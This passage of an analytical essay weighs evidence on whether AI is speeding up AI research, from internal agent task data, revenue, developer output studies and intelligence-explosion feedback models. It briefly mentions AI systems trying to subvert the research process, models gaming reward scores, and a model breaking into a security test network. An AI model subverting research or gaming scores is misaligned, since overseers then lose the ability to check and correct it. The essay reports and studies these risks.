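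A fuller test would give models and human experts the same open-ended research tasks and have the same coding agent run all the experiments, so that differences in programming skill could not affect the result. If a model got as far as the experts with half the experimental compute, the effect would be like doubling that compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.4, even if nobody worked any faster. This is an upper bound because real teams already use AI to help choose their experiments.

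Public competitions offer evidence from outside the companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the target loss and hardware are fixed, so each dated record gives a ratio of training speeds. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 study that classified contributions to the speedrun as human or agent and examined what such contests can show about the acceleration of AI research. This design avoids self-reports and disputes over which scale to use. But entrants who work with an agent are hard to classify, a burst of records may only mean that more people are competing, and some tricks that help a tiny model don't help a large one.

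### The length of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published figures on what becomes of the work its researchers give to agents. A classifier reads the sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates of success without human help from the company's November report:

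| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone.

To compare these data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with benchmarks, the writer Ramez Naam converted the same models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons at 80% success. These horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His other ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the six or seven hours the benchmarks suggest. Naam concludes that the best-known charts badly mislead people about what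 AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

The two horizons measure different things, and much of the gap could come from whose time they count. METR's horizon is based on the time a contractor new to the project would need. When METR compared contractors with maintainers on its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the codebase, work that takes that researcher 12 minutes could take a contractor one to three and a half hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

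Real work also includes impossible tasks, such as reproducing a bug that never existed. Naam discusses this objection, and the published rates allow a rough test of it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the October rates gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%, close to Naam's figure. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, success on the rest would be a quarter higher than reported, and the 80% horizon would rise to about 44 minutes, narrowing the gap by a factor of less than three.

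OpenAI's data uses a stricter definition of success. Researchers' requests are often vague, unlike METR's tasks, and any intervention rules out an unaided success, even if the agent would have recovered by itself. By contrast, a benchmark pass can overstate how useful the work is. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code that passes the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also an estimate. At five ECI points per doubling, an error of five points would halve or double it.

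These problems affect Naam's claim about growth less, because a constant difference in definitions cancels out when comparing the same company's figures from two dates. The same rough curve puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is only somewhat slower than on the public benchmarks. But the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but the range of tasks people can rely on them for hardly grew. Both 80% figures are little more than guesses, because they lie far below the shortest band in the table. They would also understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as agents improved. Still, Naam's own 80% series for OpenAI also grew slowly from June to October.

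Low reliability limits how long people can leave agents alone, but agents can still provide a useful uplift. Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to explain and check, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. A researcher who always tries the agent first, and does the task by hand when it fails, spends 1.9 hours on average, an uplift of 1.6. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still save a third of the researcher's time if its work is quick to check. On work where a mistake stays hidden for weeks, the same agent could waste more time than it saves.

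### What developers could publish

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. They expect no single metric to be reliable and intend them to be used together.

Three of the measures that Chan and colleagues suggest need only a company's existing accounts: the number and seniority of researchers, the division of compute between activities, and spending on compute as a share of all research spending. If AI is replacing labour, the compute share should rise and more compute should go to running models inside the company. Each measure is ambiguous, since more expensive chips also raise the compute share, and a company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them. Chan and colleagues also suggest listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, which would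 show how much authority a company has given them.

Other metrics are harder to collect. Trials could compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, though they are expensive and the results depend on how expert the people are. Gains in compute efficiency, measured as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, would show whether the extra activity produces better methods. Several metrics concern safety, such as how often AI-written work has defects at each level of human review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams. Because much of this data is commercially sensitive, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

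Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would be especially useful for the dispute over merged code. Kwa's model gives an uplift close to 3 whether researchers now spend 17% or 83% of their time coding, but only if they spent about half of it coding before they had coding agents. Records from that period would test this assumption, and current records would show whether AI has freed researchers to think or has mainly given them more code to look after.

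## Signs outside the laboratories

People who build AI tools may overrate them, but customers must decide whether they are worth paying for. Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Prices can differ from the value of the work, but Todd expects them to be too low more often than too high, because paid models face fierce competition from open-source ones. The leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a pace that would multiply it by 8 in a year.

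### Two steady firms, one accelerating total

The growth rate of a total can rise even if the growth rates of its parts don't. If firm A's revenue triples every year and firm B's starts out much smaller but grows tenfold every year, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as B's share increases.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $90m | $10m | $100m | |
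| Year 1 | $270m | $100m | $370m | 3.7-fold |
| Year 2 | $810m | $1,000m | $1,810m | 4.9-fold |
| Year 3 | $2,430m | $10,000m | $12,430m | 6.9-fold |

The total's growth is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

growth of total = share of A × growth of A + share of B × growth of B

B has 27% of the revenue at the start of year 2, so total revenue that year grows by a factor of 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 10, or about 4.9. As long as each firm keeps its own growth rate, the faster one gains share and total revenue grows faster every year, approaching tenfold annual growth.

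Todd's figures fit this pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. But the shift in share can't explain all of the rise to 8. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year, so Anthropic still had less than half of their combined revenue. Even with equal shares, growth of 4 and 10 would average only 7. Anthropic's growth had also sped up, with revenue roughly tripling in the first three months of 2026.

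In April, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's pace. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). OpenAI's rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 4.7-fold, the same as in 2025. If Anthropic had kept growing tenfold and OpenAI three-and-a-half-fold, the total would have grown about sevenfold. So the acceleration of early 2026 had ended by the third quarter, though a single quarter is a short period to annualise.

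### What a run rate measures

Companies more often publish a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The first two of Anthropic's figures below are from Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The July figure is from The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), and the last two are from Ehsan.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Growth since the previous date, annualised |
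|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9bn | |
| Late May 2026 | $47bn | about 50-fold |
| End of July | just over $65bn | 7-fold |
| End of September | $71bn | 1.7-fold |
| End of October | $81bn | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the run rate a lot. Anthropic warns in its filing that the run rate can swing with holidays and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

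Figures for OpenAI, which is still private, are less reliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Ten days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cited a Financial Times report of nearly $50 billion for September and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that revenue was still at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's target.

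OpenAI's models kept improving that autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network at well under half its predecessor's cost. But several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals', so revenue can stall at one company while the field advances.

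Adding the companies' revenues together removes most of that problem but not the effect of prices. If a developer halves its price and customers buy four times as much, revenue only doubles. Limited supply can also hold revenue down. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its pace of early 2026 because there wasn't enough compute to serve the demand, so the later slowdown may partly reflect a shortage of chips. And some revenue depends little on what the models can do. OpenAI says its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", but advertisers pay for an audience, which can grow without any improvement in the model.

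### More code, few more releases

Revenue shows what customers spend. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares that spending with output at one software company, following 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts.

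Pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21 a month to 44. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then grew further as they used it more. Some of the doubling may have had other causes, since the company's output was also rising for reasons common to all staff. He et al. compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a 1.46-fold gain to AI.

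Spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. Anyone who judged AI's usefulness by this customer's payments would have overestimated the growth in the customer's output more than tenfold. The company set no limit on spending, so its developers had little reason to economise.

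The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over some of the work. The rate at which the company later reversed changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, finds a wider gap between activity and results. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because someone who hadn't adopted by the later date might have been using another AI tool privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

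| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the people who review and launch it. In a simplified version with one stage, equal weights and a fixed amount of human work, multiplying the code by *x* multiplies the finished output by

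[½ *x*^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also doubled the work done at the human stage, output would double. Releases could therefore rise slowly for years and then jump once AI takes over the last human steps.

The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but less or hardly at all on Google Play and SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps have almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could be.

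### Why these signs come late

User counts are even harder to interpret than revenue. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, a 12.5-fold increase, while its quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold. The increase in customers could include both new ones and existing ones who spent more. Adoption has to level off once nearly everyone uses AI, however good the models become. He and colleagues cite a survey in which over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026. They also note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, fired engineers who wouldn't adopt it, so some use reflects orders from management.

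Output rises only after firms have reorganized their work around a new model, and researchers need more months to collect the data. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025. The software company took ten months to reach its target, and the study of the company ends in April 2026, so the study could have missed most of the effect of any acceleration that began in October.

The findings of the two studies also differ on whether new models make a visible difference. Demirer et al. found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. He et al. found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after three launches, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Their estimate is imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of those launches. It also can't detect a benefit that reached everyone at once.

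When the lag between what models can do and how well firms use them shrinks, it can look like acceleration. If firms' use of AI is 12 months behind what the models allow at the start of a year and six months behind at the end, they have absorbed 18 months of progress in 12. Judging by their output, AI would appear to be improving one and a half times as fast as before, even if the models were improving at the same rate. This catching up probably contributed to the spike in disclosed software flaws in 2026, as more organisations began using AI to search for them.

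Revenue, adoption and software output are therefore better measures of an impact takeoff than of a capability takeoff. They can show that AI has become useful, but they are a poor guide to when the models changed, and flat figures are weak evidence that the models haven't changed.

### Years of progress per year

Cotra's measure, years of progress in physical technology per calendar year, avoids some of these problems. The baseline for a year of progress is the average pace of the past 20 years or so. Suppose battery storage per kilogram has risen by 5% a year and then rises by 28% in a single year. That is ln 1.28 / ln 1.05, or about five years of progress. An overall figure would require averaging across many fields, and people would disagree about how to weight them.

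This measure doesn't depend on how AI companies price or advertise their products, and it captures what would matter most about a fast takeoff. Cotra points out that a six-month lead in AI could give a country a lead of centuries in weapons. But the measure could be a poor warning sign, because on the fast view physical technology barely improves while AI is improving itself, and the figure would stay near one until AI was far beyond human ability. On the slow view, self-improvement also needs automated factories, so signs would appear in those factories before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking.

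Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects have to pass through institutions that change slowly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 13 years to eight and a half, so the drug arrives only about one and a half times as fast. Halving the trial time as well would cut the total to four and a half years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat the bottleneck as something to work on, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators operate. Long trials also don't limit how many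 drugs can be tested at once. With enough trial capacity, faster discovery could eventually produce many more drugs a year, though the first would still take eight and a half years.

Better models alone wouldn't refute the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out this view and counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. After GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the argument. The more serious challenge is the fast-takeoff view that a superintelligence would find ways around institutions or do without them, which Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. Slow adoption of today's tools is little evidence for or against the fast-takeoff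 view, because these tools still depend on people to review, approve and buy what they produce.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

Cotra's essay and the one by Kapoor and colleagues both imply dated forecasts for the next two years, though neither states them. In Cotra's illustration, AI automates scientists' intellectual work in the middle of 2028. If that happened and the fast view were right, 2027 would look fairly ordinary outside the AI companies, and physical technology would begin to advance by decades or centuries at a time around the end of 2028 or soon after. If the slow view were right instead, robotics and chip manufacturing should already be advancing noticeably faster in 2027 and early 2028, and the acceleration would continue for years.

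Kapoor and colleagues expect test scores to keep rising quickly through 2028. They expect medicine, law and other regulated work to change much more slowly, with the fastest change where institutions have reformed. They also see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models.

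Revenue and software releases in 2027 could look much the same whether the fast view or that of Kapoor and colleagues is right. The repeated research tests should be more informative. If reviewers still reject agents' papers in 2028 while benchmark scores rise sharply, early automation of research will look much less likely. If reviewers start to accept the papers, the fast view will gain support, but Kapoor and colleagues could still be right that hospitals, courts and factories will take years to change.

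## When a research speed-up would feed on itself

The fast view of takeoff depends on a loop inside AI companies, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. An explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Economists weigh the two effects with an equation adapted from a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995.

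### The feedback equation

Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a given number of chips can do, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the payoff from more effort. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, every doubling of software halves the growth that the same effort can produce.

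While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to stop growth from slowing. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ*/*β* is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as software improves, even with no new chips or staff. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows.

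With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1.2, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With the same *β* and *λ* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Case (*β* = 1) | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
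| *λ* = 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| *λ* = 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| *λ* = 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |
| *λ* = 1.2, with fixed experiment chips | 1.32 | 73 months | 23 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would take 46 months. The ratio *λ*/*β* determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference *λ* − *β* determines how sharply. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

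The bottom row adds the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally:

*R* = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

AI labour grows with *A*, but if the number of chips is fixed, *R* grows only with *A*^½. The exponent in the growth equation becomes *λ*/2 − *β* = −0.4, so the accelerating case becomes a slowing one. The loop would sustain itself only if *λ*/*β* exceeded 2.

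A loop that fails this test can still speed up research a great deal, because companies keep buying chips. For software to grow at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the harder ideas, so

growth of software = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of research effort

Suppose a company used to triple both its researchers and its chips every year. AI then takes over the research labour, and the chips keep tripling. AI labour now grows with both the software and the chips, and software progress settles at 1 / (1 − ½ × *λ*/*β*) times its old rate. If *λ*/*β* is 1.2, progress becomes two and a half times as fast, which outsiders would see as a large trend break but not an explosion.

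### What research has returned so far

Researchers can also use the steady-growth formula to measure the ratio, which economists call the return to research. If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues used chess programs, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used computer vision and language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson drew on several fields.

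| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |

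Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and nearly all the ranges include 1. The main difficulty is measuring the numerator, the rate of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If research effort triples every year, those figures imply returns from 0.4 to 2.1.

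The denominator, growth in research effort, has become uncertain too. Most studies measure effort by the number of staff or chips, each of which has grown about two- to threefold a year. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster than headcount, and estimates of the return based on headcount would be too high.

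Tadepalli also argues that the single ratio leaves out a second condition. AI must keep getting more efficient at the tasks it automates, but the share of tasks it can do at all must also grow quickly, or researchers end up waiting for people to finish the rest. The returns in the table concern efficiency. To estimate the return for the share of tasks, he starts from METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days, and attributes a little under half of that growth to software. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1.

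That large number warrants caution because METR chose its tasks to test models and did not sample them from AI researchers' everyday work. If real research contains more very long projects than METR's task set does, each doubling of the horizon automates less. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model leaves out experiment compute, which would weaken the loop, and AI with better research judgement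 than any person, which would strengthen it.

### Is one index point worth 15% more research?

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, presented the paper in a July 2026 research note for METR (2026). It breaks the loop into three links that researchers could measure separately:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software on AI ability > 1

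Each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, so multiplying the links gives the strength of the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. For the last link they use the ECI, which has risen about one point for each 15% or so of extra effective compute. They assume that better software has the same effect as more chips. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

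Nobody has measured the middle link well. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start and, for the end, used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That works out to 9% a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09), which is too little for the speed-up to feed on itself. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only labour. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold uplift in labour doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point.

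However, the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. The paper's return of 1 assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but estimates of that growth vary widely between studies. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper lists, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough, though the 4% still wouldn't, so the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on which growth estimate is used.

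The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Later staff reports from Anthropic don't clearly show this. Reported uplift tripled between April and the autumn. METR measured a rise of 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index, or 14 to 15 points in six months, so reported uplift grew by about 8% per point.

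Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them. METR's note does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Working backward from a doubled pace

Cotra reasons in the other direction, from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled to how much faster its researchers must have become. Part of that progress comes from chips, whose contribution hasn't sped up, so software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess to about 10, close to the 12 that staff report.

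Cotra is referring to speed. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less because they would get in each other's way. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The opening step assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. Using METR's guess of about 80% instead changes the answer only modestly. AI's own contribution would then be a factor of 1.8, so software must run 2.2 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds of all progress, or 2.6 times as fast if it supplied half. Labour must run 4.8 to 6.8 times as fast.

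The squaring step is shakier. It comes from the Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies inputs raised to fixed powers and implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general formula lets the elasticity of substitution differ from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If the weights are equal and experiment compute stays on its old path, the required speed-up of labour is as follows.

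| Elasticity of substitution | Software twice as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | infinite | impossible | impossible |

If the elasticity were 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double software progress. METR's account of Anthropic would then be wrong unless the company had also given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

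We can't yet tell from the data which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour could readily replace compute in one version of their model but hardly at all in the other.

Cotra's final step, from 4–9 up to 10, is a guess, but the feedback equation gives it a size. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows 2.5 times as fast. After *t* years it is 3^(1.5*t*) times as good as it would have been, and the remaining ideas are harder to match. With *λ* = 1 and equal weights for labour and compute, the labour speed-up that keeps the faster pace going is

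6.25 × 27^(*t* × *β*/*λ*)

| Time since the faster pace began | Return to research of 1 | Return to research of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9 |
| 6 months | 32 | 14 |
| 12 months | 169 | 32 |

METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, about a year before its report, and nobody at Anthropic claims an uplift of 32, let alone 169. So at least one assumption is wrong. Software progress may have sped up less than 2.5-fold, or most of the speed-up may be recent. Reinforcement learning may have made new easy ideas available, or the return to research may be higher than most estimates. If software progress only doubled and the return is 2, the twelve-month figure is 12, the same as the staff's own. The match could easily be a coincidence, but it illustrates why a doubling sustained by AI for a year would be evidence of a high return.

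### Chips, data and harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a company already uses that much of its compute for experiments, its automated researchers could easily end up waiting for chips. But better software also lets researchers do more with the same chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. If all experiments came to need less compute in this way, experiment compute would in effect grow with *A*, and the loop would behave as it did before chips became a limit.

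This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Many ideas that work in small models stop working in large ones, and a full-size test takes just as many chips however good the software is. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. Developers could find out by giving some teams twice the chips and others twice the agents. The paper also suggests a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much each would help.

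A related worry is that past software gains depended on growing training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else. If only the scale-independent part continued once compute stopped growing, software would improve by about 9% a year, and the return to research would be around 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt such a sharp slowdown. Researchers looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs.

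#### Whether AI can make its own data

Several researchers, including Ege Erdil and his co-authors, think that a lack of good data could hold back AI's abilities however good the algorithms become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a study in which a student compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) nevertheless treats this result as evidence that a research speed-up could feed on itself. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially, which is ordinary machine-learning work that AI could take over.

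That is a good answer for pretraining, though filtering may be a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about data for later training, such as practice environments for reinforcement learning, which AI could help build. The harder part is deciding what the environments should reward. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, argues that turning a vague goal into a score that models can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that AI research already has good scores, such as the loss on unseen text or the time a model needs to master a new video game. Such scores make it easier to tell whether an idea worked, but someone still has to notice which abilities they don't measure.

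The feedback loop could speed up some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow skills have to improve for the loop to run, so software progress could accelerate for years while AI improved slowly at work that is hard to check.

#### Naam's case against an explosion

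Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden leap to superintelligence soon. Replacing Anthropic's fourfold figure with the gain of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers gives a gap of about that size. Spread over 16 points, those gains are 2% to 4% a point, which is between a seventh and a quarter of what the loop would need to sustain itself when the return to research is 1. With a return of 2, the gap would be half as large.

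Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments that agents still automate only short pieces of research, that progress needs exponentially more chips and money, and that the pace of progress had not picked up. Naam made the last argument in September, when the public index was still following its earlier trend. METR's report of a doubling inside Anthropic came six weeks later and is the strongest evidence against that argument.

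The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress costs more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The feedback equation already includes this effect. In both worked cases *β* is 1, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate, yet progress accelerates in one and slows in the other. Rising costs are therefore evidence against an explosion only if they rise faster than AI adds research effort.

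A METR experiment from July 2026 compared what people and agents achieve for the same money in speeding up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars a run. If all AI research were like this, running more copies of the same agent would soon add nothing. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run and shows only the effect of spending more on one model. The feedback loop is supposed to work through better models, which might find ideas that their predecessors would have missed however much was spent.

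Patel points to mathematics, where AI went within three years from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects the same in AI research, since both fields reward persistence and connecting distant ideas, and both give answers that a computer can check. The comparison is weakest on the compute those checks need. Checking a proof takes very little, but checking an idea for training a large model can mean training one. Judgement about which experiments to run therefore matters more in AI research than in mathematics. AI's judgement seems to be improving. On a set of real research decisions, Mythos Preview's choices beat those of Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

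#### Spurts and delays

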